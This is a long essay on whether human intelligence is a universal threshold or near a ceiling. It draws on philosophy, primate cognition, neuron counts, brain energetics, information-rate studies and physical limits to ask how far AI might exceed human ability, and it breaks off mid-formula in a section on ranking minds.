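At one step a second, an 80-year life allows about 2.5 billion steps. The deadline could also be a chess clock or the spread of an epidemic.

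For other problems, extra speed hardly matters. Deutsch's example is the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 30 cities there are about $4 \times 10^{30}$ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about 140 trillion years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about two more cities in the same time. But a method published in 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups. For 30 cities it takes roughly $10^{12}$ steps, or less than 20 minutes on the slower computer.

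This matters because the better method came from an idea, not from faster hardware. Deutsch can say that any person could have had the idea eventually, but random typing would also produce it eventually. So we learn little about how two minds compare from knowing that both could eventually reach the same idea.

Speed is also less useful when the answer depends on experiments. In the dialogue Walker hosted, Pinker argued that a very fast machine would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish, and Deutsch agreed. A mind a thousand times as fast as ours would probably have a greater advantage in mathematics than in medicine.

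Deutsch's main reply to this is that people can acquire whatever speed and memory another mind has. They have been doing so since they invented writing, and they could one day add computers to their brains. That may well be possible, but then the claim is about what people could become. By that standard chimpanzees have no limits either, since Deutsch thinks surgery could make one a person. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How Smart Are Humans?* allows that language might make a mind able to represent anything, but still thinks a genius running 10,000 times as fast on 10,000 processors would effectively be a god. At that speed, even one processor would do a century of thinking in under four days.

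### General or universal

LeCun and Hassabis had a similar argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence, the usual model for it, is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, where playing well means searching through huge numbers of possible moves, and brains lack the speed and memory to do that.

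Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that human brains are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was struck that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

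Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in 2026 that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They wrote that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A rough count supports them. A task with 60 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer is a table with $2^{60}$ rows, or about $10^{18}$. Almost all such tables have no pattern, so the only way to master one is to memorise every row, which takes about $10^{18}$ bits. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ connections, and even at 10 bits each they couldn't store one table. So people fail at almost every task of this kind. But with 300 inputs, a table has more rows than the observable universe has atoms, so every possible mind fails at almost every task of this size. The count shows that all minds are specialised,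 but it gives no reason to think that people are more specialised than a mind has to be.

Both sides also mention the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally.

Suppose a child has seen the sun rise on ten mornings and has to predict the eleventh. There are $2^{11}$, or 2,048, possible records of eleven mornings with or without a sunrise. Only two begin with ten sunrises, one with a sunrise on the eleventh morning and one without. If both count equally, predicting a sunrise is no better than predicting none. The same is true after any other ten mornings, so every rule for predicting the eleventh, however sensible or silly, is right in exactly half of the 2,048 records.

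For search, let $f$ be any function from one finite set to another, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two methods of looking for its highest value that never test the same point twice. If $d_m$ is the list of values found in the first $m$ tests, then

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

In words, any given list of results is as likely with one method as with the other, once we add up over all functions.

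The theorem does prove that no learner can succeed without assumptions that suit its surroundings, so no mind is the best at every conceivable problem. But the real world doesn't contain all conceivable problems in equal numbers. It has regularities, and a learner that expects the sun to rise again does better than one that doesn't. Averaged over all problems, Einstein would do no better than a mouse, so the theorem doesn't show how far apart they are in the world we live in. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids this limitation by giving simpler environments more weight.

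Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, separately from the theorem, that a system with a fixed supply of energy does worse at each task the more tasks it has to learn. This is a good reason to build specialised machines, but it doesn't show whether another kind of mind could understand things that people can't.

Hassabis is probably right about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun is right about what it can learn with the resources it has. Neither point shows that a threshold separates people from other animals, because a chimpanzee's brain may also be approximately a Turing machine.

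### Problems that may be closed to people

Some thinkers believe there are things people could never understand, however long they had. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He compares people to a rat in a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Rats are good at mazes, but no rat could learn this one because rats can't form the concept of a prime. Chomsky expects people to have similar limits, because the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so fast must also make other ways of thinking unavailable to them, just as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings.

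The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. People know their experiences only through introspection and neurons only through the senses, and McGinn concluded that neither route leads to whatever connects the two. He thought the connection was entirely natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

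Deutsch has several replies. He told Patel that if some idea did need special brain hardware, that hardware could only be another computer. People could then add an artificial device to their brains that sent the same signals and did the same job. He also said that anyone who claims something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians, for example, rely on a proof that some propositions are undecidable, not on a warning against pride. In his book he compares a realm that only superhumans could explain to the realm of the Greek gods, since believing in either puts part of the world beyond explanation.

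The comparison with the gods doesn't work, because something can have an explanation that only some minds can follow. Dogs can't understand quantum theory, for example, but it isn't supernatural. Deutsch would say that people, unlike dogs, are universal explainers, but that is the claim McGinn and Chomsky doubt.

His demand for a reason is harder to dismiss. McGinn offers one, but it assumes that people can't form concepts very far from what they perceive, and physicists now work with many that nobody could picture. Predictions of permanent ignorance also have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, and by 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had identified elements in the Sun from its light. Comte, though, was worried that people would lack evidence rather than concepts. Nobody has confirmed that any problem is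 closed to people, but we shouldn't expect them to, because a problem closed to people would look to us just like one that nobody has solved yet.

Nobody can explain primes to Chomsky's rat, which also puts it at a disadvantage. Most people would never have thought of prime numbers by themselves, but they learn about them in an afternoon at school.

### Language and the ratchet

Some psychologists and anthropologists think that this ability to learn from others is the real threshold. Their case rests on evidence about people and animals, not on universality. Michael Tomasello, in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), compares human culture to a ratchet because each generation copies the skills of the last accurately enough to keep them, then improves them. Chimpanzees have traditions too, such as cracking nuts with stones, but he argues that they rarely improve them.

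Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are surprisingly helpless without their culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and turned to nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely, but Burke and Wills did not follow the full method, and both died.

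A simple model shows how much accurate copying matters. Suppose a group has $K$ skills, passes on a fraction $f$ of them to the next generation, and invents $a$ new ones in each generation. Then

$$K_{\text{next}} = fK + a$$

and if $f$ is less than 1 the number of skills settles at $a/(1-f)$. With one invention per generation, a group that passes on half its skills ends up with 2. At 90% it has 10, at 99% it has 100, and at 99.9% it has 1,000. The last group is no more inventive than the first. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland studied a more detailed model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012). They also found that small improvements in copying could set off cumulative culture, while the rate of new inventions mattered little.

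If this is what happened, human achievements show a sharp break even though the underlying abilities changed gradually. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, reach a similar view. They think the greatest human achievements require language, invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. Many animals have all of these to some degree except complex language. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects, and chimpanzees sometimes finish shaping a tool before they first try it. Pothos and Widdows therefore reject the idea that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals, and attribute human achievements to the "community of knowledge" that language, especially written language, makes possible. But language is a large exception, and a defender of the threshold claim could argue that language is the threshold.

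### Children and apes

The best-known test of the cultural view is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Tomasello and colleagues. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what somebody was trying to do.

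On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, against 36% for the chimpanzees and 33% for the orangutans. The largest gap was in learning by watching, where Henrich notes that most children scored 100% and most apes scored zero. If people only had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people evolved special social skills, which give children access to their culture's knowledge.

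Frans de Waal and colleagues objected to the comparison in a 2008 letter to *Science*, pointing out that only the children were dealing with their own species. Upbringing may matter too. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) gave similar tasks to a small group of apes that had grown up among people who communicated with them constantly. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, particularly at communication, and their scores were close to those of the children in the 2007 study.

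The tasks may also be too crude to measure the difference between species. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues (2012) found that baboons and macaques, whose brains are much smaller, did about as well as the apes on most of them.

Age also complicates the comparison. Victoria Wobber and colleagues (2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two they did equally well on the physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead on those too, while the apes had hardly improved. Tomasello's side can attribute this to the children's two extra years of learning from other people, while someone who believes in a general advantage can say that it takes a few years to appear. The equal scores at two and a half are consistent with both explanations.

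### Counting neurons

Brain anatomy shows little sign of a sudden break. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain that size. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, compared with her estimates of about 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans and 6 billion for chimpanzees.

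People have less than three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, arranged in much the same way. People do have the advantage of tightly packed neurons, but they share it with monkeys and other primates. Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, would weigh about 35 kilograms.

Neuron counts don't rank species reliably either. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people, but nearly all are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. That suggested counting only cortical neurons. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. If that figure is right, having more cortical neurons than people do isn't enough to produce anything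 like human achievements, at least in an animal without hands or humanlike language.

This evidence fits the cultural view fairly well. It doesn't rule out a change in how the neurons connect, which no count would detect.

### Whether the step can be repeated

*How Smart Are Humans?* uses the cultural view to question how far intelligence can exceed the human level. The usual argument is that people are vastly more intelligent than other primates, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide. But suppose people are only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and language accounts for the rest of the difference. Language was a one-off gain, and a mind that already has it can't necessarily get a similar gain again. In that case, future machines might be geniuses without being incomprehensibly far beyond us.

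The ratchet model gives this view some support, because the fraction of skills that a group passes on can't exceed 100%. Once writing and schools have brought it close to that limit, further improvements in copying can't have as large an effect as earlier ones did.

However, other quantities in the model have no such limit. At 100%, the group's skills grow by $a$ every generation, so the group can still speed up that growth by inventing more or by shortening its generations. A physicist needs more than 20 years of education to learn part of what earlier physicists knew, but if a mind were a program, a complete copy might take minutes. A reply under the LessWrong post makes this point and adds that such minds might also be able to merge. With one generation a day instead of one every 25 years, skills would build up about 9,000 times as fast if each generation still invented as much.

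Human language is also a slow way to pass on knowledge. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured speech in 17 languages and found that they all carry information at around 39 bits a second. An ordinary home internet connection is more than a million times as fast.

The post is therefore right that we can't infer from the gap between chimpanzees and people that another gap of the same size lies above us. But language being a one-time gain doesn't rule out other large gains.

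### Whether rarity implies a limit

*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024) goes much further and concludes that nothing smarter than people can evolve anywhere. Miles begins with *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry list eight great changes in how living things store and pass on information, including the origin of sexual reproduction and ending with human language. He argues that intelligence in other animals can't rise very far, because cleverer animals are better at cheating one another and their groups fall apart. In his account, language and shared ideas let people escape this limit and live in enormous groups. How people lived then depended on culture, and natural selection had nothing left to act on, so their intelligence stopped rising. He expects the same to happen on any planet.

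One problem is that culture didn't stop natural selection. Within the last 10,000 years, the cultural practice of keeping dairy animals caused selection for gene variants that let adults digest milk, and these variants became common in several populations. Miles would need to show that selection for intelligence has stopped, and that it would stop in every species that learnt to speak.

He also stresses that only one species in more than a billion has made the transition. But high intelligence might be rare for other reasons. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and in stable conditions the benefits may not justify it. If most species would gain nothing from high intelligence, its rarity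 is evidence about their circumstances, not about how intelligent a mind can be.

We also can't conclude much from the lack of another transition since language. Eight transitions in about four billion years is an average of one every 500 million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Even if another transition were possible and occurred at the average rate, the chance of one in that time would be about 0.06%.

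## The case that human intelligence is near a ceiling

Miles thinks human intelligence stopped rising because culture took over from natural selection. It might also have stopped because brains have little room left to improve. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, the science writer Douglas Fox (2011) asked whether physics prevents any brain made of neurons from becoming much more powerful than ours. A limit on brains would not be enough to establish the ceiling claim, which covers every possible mind, but biologists have studied the limits of brains longer than those of any other thinking system.

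### What a brain costs to run

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight and takes 20% to 25% of the energy the body uses at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting energy at about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3% to 4% in most other mammals.

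The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014) used brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, this use is equivalent to 66% of the body's resting energy use and 43% of all the energy the child needs in a day. From infancy to puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain needs more glucose. This fits the idea that human childhood is so long because a child can't supply enough energy for a fast-growing body and a human brain at once.

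If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain twice as large would use another 400 kilocalories a day in an adult, about the energy in 100 grams of sugar. A child at the age when the brain takes its largest share of the body's energy would need 43% more food. Most families in rich countries could afford that, but a forager's child might have died in a bad season. Energy is therefore a good explanation for why humans didn't evolve larger brains, but much of that limit disappeared once food became cheap.

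### Longer wires

In a larger brain, signals have further to travel along the axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Scientific American reports that a signal takes over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. In other words, speed $v$ rises with the square root of width $d$:

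$$v \propto \sqrt{d}$$

If a brain doubled in length, width and height, it would have 8 times the volume. Signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. An axon without myelin, a fatty coating, would have to be four times as wide to reach that speed. Since it would also be twice as long, it would take up 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times as much space. Many long axons do have myelin, which makes speed rise roughly in proportion to width, so they would need only 8 times the space. That would still leave no room for extra long connections between the additional neurons.

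Larger species have thicker axons, but not thick enough to prevent longer delays, and wiring takes up a larger share of their brains. Larger brains also have more specialised areas, with relatively few long connections between them. Biologists used to see this specialisation as a mark of intelligence, but the neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks it is mostly a way of coping with the wiring problem.

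In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. This is a correlation, but it suggests that saving on long connections lowers intelligence as well as slowing reactions.

### The thinnest workable axon

Thinner axons would leave room for more connections, but heat limits how thin they can be. An axon carries signals through ion channels, which are protein valves in its membrane. When some channels open, charged atoms flow in and change the voltage, which opens channels further along and sends a pulse down the axon. The channels are so small that random thermal motion can also open them.

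Random channel openings average out in a thick axon. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being open at any moment. In a thick axon with 10,000 channels, about 100 will be open, give or take 10. In a thin axon with 100 channels, about one will be open, give or take one, so the random variation is as large as the average. A single open channel also changes the voltage more in a thin axon, and can set off a pulse that the neuron didn't send.

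Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated axons in 2005 and found that accidental pulses began to appear in those between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres wide, according to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) explains that these pulses become more frequent as axons get thinner, and make communication impossible below about 0.1 micrometres. Faisal and Laughlin modelled squid axons at 6°C and rodent axons at 36°C and found the same kinds of noise in both, although the two have different channels. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide, each pulse had lost about a quarter of its information after two millimetres.

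Many real axons are not much thicker than this. Axons linking neighbouring cells in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres, and a common type in the cerebellum averages 0.2. Narrowing an axon from 0.3 to 0.2 micrometres would save more than half its volume, but would make its signals noisier and about 18% slower. Small cell bodies have a similar problem. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* adds that the smallest ones would have no room for the mitochondria needed to power their pulses.

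The minimum width of an axon is the closest thing to a hard limit that anyone has found in the brain. But rats have axons close to that width, and people are far more intelligent than rats, so we can't infer much from this limit about the most a brain can do.

### Getting born

The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described another possible limit in 1960. Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, but a baby with a large brain needs a wide birth canal. He proposed that human babies therefore evolved to be born early, while their heads still fit. A newborn human's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee.

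Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. A woman's body can sustain only about twice its normal resting energy use for months, and after nine months of pregnancy the growing fetus pushes it to that limit. They calculated that the birth canal would need to be only about three centimetres wider for babies to be born with 40% of their adult brain size. Anna Warrener and colleagues (2015) then found that women with wider hips don't use more energy to walk or run, which removes the usual reason for thinking the pelvis can't widen.

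Defenders of the pelvic explanation reply that a wider birth canal gives less support to the organs above it. They can also point to obstructed labour, which still kills many women without access to surgery. If a wider pelvis had no drawbacks, evolution should have reduced those deaths long ago. Both limits may have mattered, at different times or for different mothers.

One argument for a ceiling is that a mother's pelvis or metabolism limits how large a baby's brain can be at birth. Surgeons can get around the pelvis with a caesarean, but can't yet do much about metabolism. Neither limit fixes the size of an adult's brain, because more than two thirds of its growth comes after birth.

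### Ten bits a second

A different sort of limit appears when researchers measure how fast people take in information and act on it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such measurements from nearly a century of research and from competitive sports. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a person has to pick out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities in a time $t$, then

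$$\text{rate} = \frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about $2^{226}$ orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised a pack in under 13 seconds. In typing, each new character of English carries only about one bit, because readers can usually guess it from what came before.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 300 seconds | 5 |
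| Fast typing | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The usual figure of 10 bits a second is only rough. The same survey lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, the latter from Coupé and colleagues. The speech figure is high partly because they predicted each syllable only from the one before it. Speech is more predictable with more context, and Zheng and Meister put listening to English at about 13.

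Human senses take in around a billion bits a second, but people can use only about 10 of them, and nobody has explained why. At that rate, a person who learnt day and night for 100 years would take in about four gigabytes.

This is weaker support for a ceiling than it seems. A bigger brain would be little use if so little information could get in or out, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures only how fast a person settles the outcome of a task. When someone is typing, for example, pressing a key harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. The figure also leaves out how good the outcome is. Choosing a move in a chess position with 32 legal moves takes 5 bits, so at three minutes a move, the rate is about 0.03 bits a second for both a beginner and the world champion.

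Zheng and Meister consider an explanation for this slowness that suggests intelligence could exceed the human level. The first brains steered simple animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it needs to work on only one route at a time, and human thought may have inherited this restriction. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. A player who could examine many at once would have a great advantage.

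Slow communication might also have a benefit. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep general ideas because they can't communicate much detail, and that a machine with fast connections may never need to form them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss his argument in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on what could follow human-level AI. They reply that training on human data seems to give machines many of these ideas, but they leave open whether this is enough.

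### When more of one ability costs another

Evolution could also have stopped raising human intelligence well short of any physical limit, at the point where further gains in one ability would weaken another too much. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made this case in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), which criticises the idea that more of a mental trait is always better.

Some trade-offs arise within a single task. Performance rises with concentration up to a point and then falls, because people who are too easily distracted can't finish a page, while people who concentrate too hard may miss something urgent, such as a fire. Stimulant drugs show a similar pattern. They often help people who start with poor attention, but do little for those with good attention or even worsen their performance.

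In other cases, a gain at one task brings a loss at another. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, could recall long lists years after hearing them once. But he had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression. Details also distracted him from the meaning of what he read. This single, very unusual case shows only that such a trade-off is possible.

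Mental abilities could compete within each brain even though people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, the pattern behind the general factor. Comparisons between people can hide such trade-offs. Households with large houses tend to have expensive cars too, because the rich have more to spend on both, yet any household that spends more on its house has less left for a car. In the same way, some people may have healthier brains and do better at everything, even if each brain has to compromise. The trade-off could also be between intelligence and something that no mental test measures, such as surviving a famine.

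### When evolution leaves an improvement unmade

To tell real opportunities from false ones, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg proposed a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). For any proposed improvement to human beings, they ask why people have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer:

1. The costs or benefits have changed since our ancestors evolved.
2. The change would give people something they value, but would not have left our ancestors with more surviving descendants.
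3. Evolution could not produce the change, for example because every intermediate step was harmful or there was too little time.

If none of these applies, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. Suppose a pill improves memory by raising the level of a chemical the body already makes. Evolution could easily have raised that level, so before taking the pill we should look for side effects or a drawback that no longer matters.

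A brain 10% larger than average could be an improvement today even though evolution didn't make it the norm, because the tradeoffs have changed. It would need about 40 extra kilocalories a day in an adult and would raise a child's food needs by about 4% at the peak, which mattered in a famine but hardly matters in a country with plenty of food. A newborn's head would be about 3% wider, which would have made some births more dangerous before surgery was available. The benefits have probably grown too, since nobody had to pass exams or write software 50,000 years ago. Natural selection may also not have favored some of the abilities we value, such as understanding physics, because they didn't reliably lead to having more children.

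Evolution has also built brains of this size already. Many healthy people have brains 10% above the average, and Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours. The gain would be small, though. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Since 10% is roughly one standard deviation in brain volume, a brain that much larger would add

$$0.24 \times 15 \approx 3.6 \text{ IQ points}$$

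and only if the extra volume causes the whole difference.

The biological limits therefore seem to make further gains harder rather than impossible. Laughlin, whose work on axons is some of the best evidence for a ceiling, told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit on brain function, and that "you just have a law of diminishing returns". How much people could still gain from different genes without changing the basic human design is a separate question.

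### Limits on brains and limits on thinking

All of these limits apply to an organ that runs on blood sugar, grows inside a mother and sends signals through leaky membranes. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) argues that a machine would escape most of them. The figures show how different its situation would be:

- A data centre that uses 100 megawatts has as much power as five million brains.
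- A pulse in a fast axon, at 100 metres a second, crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time.
- A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second.

These ratios show that no physical law limits thinking systems to the power supply, size and speed of a human brain. They don't measure how much better a machine would think. A pocket calculator has faster components than a human brain, but it doesn't think better.

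Computer chips have a problem similar to channel noise. Fox wrote in 2011 that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, the presence or absence of one boron atom could make them unpredictable. Chip makers largely solved this by changing the transistor's shape so that its channel needs few or no added atoms. Evolution can't redesign neurons this way because it has to work with parts already in use. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares this to building a battleship with modified aeroplane parts.

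Another argument doesn't depend on better hardware. The best surgeon and the best mathematician are different people, but both exist, so both levels of skill are physically possible. A system that combined them, along with the best human performance at every other task, would surpass every individual person without beating anyone at their own speciality. AI Impacts notes, however, that one brain may have room for only one demanding career. The combined system might then need much more storage than a brain has, but machines can have more storage.

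Biological limits will probably keep our descendants from evolving far greater intelligence through ever larger brains. People have made progress mostly by writing things down, dividing up work and building machines. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Peak Intelligence* (2019), the neurologist Steven Novella points out that hands can play the piano even though they did not evolve for it. He expects scientific progress to slow gradually, not stop, as problems get harder. If human brains can't grasp some part of the universe, he adds, machines or altered humans might.

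### Tasks that leave no room to improve

A stronger argument for a ceiling is based on the limits of tasks rather than of brains. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw when both players play perfectly, and most adults can learn to do so in an afternoon. A mind a billion times as intelligent could not beat them. AI Impacts adds that people already get most of the available value from everyday tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. If most of life were like this, greater intelligence would bring very little benefit.

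Predicting chaotic systems is a harder case, because even a very good predictor soon reaches a limit. In weather forecasting, a small error in today's measurements grows until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at $\delta$, and ruins the forecast when it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by only about 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because the smallest disturbances grow fastest. Meteorologists think day-to-day forecasts can't reach much beyond two or three weeks, however good the measurements and the computers.

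Experiments also take time, as Pinker and Deutsch agreed. If a discovery requires six months of thinking and six months of growing plants, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast will still need six months and about four hours. That is about half the original time, and thinking even faster will not shorten it much further.

These limits will apply to any machine, but people have reached them only in the easy cases. Someone who forecasts the weather by looking at the sky does well to be right about tomorrow, while computer models are useful for about ten days. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly because the game is so small. Go also has simple rules, but it is a much larger game, and programs play it far better than any person.

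A better thinker may also need fewer experiments. Suppose a cable has a break in one of its 1,000 sections. Checking the sections one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Testing at the halfway point, then halfway along the faulty half, and so on, finds the break in 10 tests. No mind could reliably do it in fewer, so an engineer who knows this method has already reached the ceiling. In a science such as biology, where nobody knows the best order for the experiments, human researchers are presumably much further from the minimum.

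### Where the general limits lie

Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to every intelligent system. Signals can't travel faster than light, experiments and construction take time, and measurements are never perfectly precise. Some problems need more computation than any computer could do in practice, although approximate answers are often good enough. Logic also sets limits, since Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

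One of the physical limits allows a direct comparison with the brain. According to a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so 20 watts could pay for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. A brain has around $10^{14}$ connections, and on average each carries only a few signals a second, which makes fewer than $10^{15}$ signals. Even if each signal did as much work as 1,000 erasures, physics would allow several thousand times as much computation on the same power. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to put the brain at the limit.

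Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence. Their practical reason is that machines have advantages that grow with computing power, such as larger working memories and the ability to copy everything one system has learnt into another. Their theoretical reason draws on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, on which the human level is not a special point. Hutter has defined an agent, called AIXI, that gets the highest possible score on this measure. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and in principle they get closer with more computing power.

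Their conclusion applies at least to groups of AI systems working together, but not necessarily to a single system. A million copies of a human-level mind could outperform any one person, much as a large company does, even if no single mind could be much more intelligent than a human. The theory also doesn't show that progress is practical. The simplest approximations to AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in score.

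Ord asks where a process in which AI systems build better AI systems would stop. He gives a series of possible ceilings:

1. Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, would lose a game that started too heavily against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems or other agents.
2. Resources are finite. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
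3. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. The best possible neural network may fall far short of what a different kind of program could do on the same hardware.
5. The available training data may lack information that some skills require.
6. The first system in the process may have flaws that stop it from getting even that far.

The first ceiling is the level of a perfect reasoner, and it is the only one that applies to every mind regardless of its resources. People are not close to it, as their trouble with mental arithmetic shows. The second ceiling depends on how much matter and energy a mind can use. A brain uses 20 watts, while the Sun emits $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts.

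The other four ceilings depend on how engineers build AI, so they could be below the human level, near it or far above it. The data ceiling is the most likely of these to be near the human level, because people wrote much of what AI systems learn from. Even if neural networks on silicon chips stalled there, another design might go further.

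## The case that no single scale can rank minds

Ord's list of ceilings and Yudkowsky's line both rely on the assumption that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected that assumption in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED magazine. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, running from a small animal to a genius and then to machines. He traces this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution, on which fish turn into reptiles, reptiles into mammals and mammals into people. Biologists now draw a branching tree with every living species at the tip of a branch, and Kelly concludes that cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans. But this doesn't show that there is no ladder of intelligence, because equally evolved species can still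 be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and snails can be on speed.

His better argument is that mental abilities don't fall on a single scale. He names eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has a measurement that would rank them. He says the squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, but the experiments support a more modest claim. Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman found in 1991 that grey squirrels could return to nuts they had buried up to 12 days earlier. A safer example would have been Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird that hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Hardly anybody could do that without taking notes, an ability nutcrackers lack.

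How much this matters depends on how closely abilities go together. Suppose that one mind outranks another only if it is better at every ability on some list, and that the $k$ abilities on the list are unrelated. If we pick two minds at random, the chance that one of them outranks the other is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

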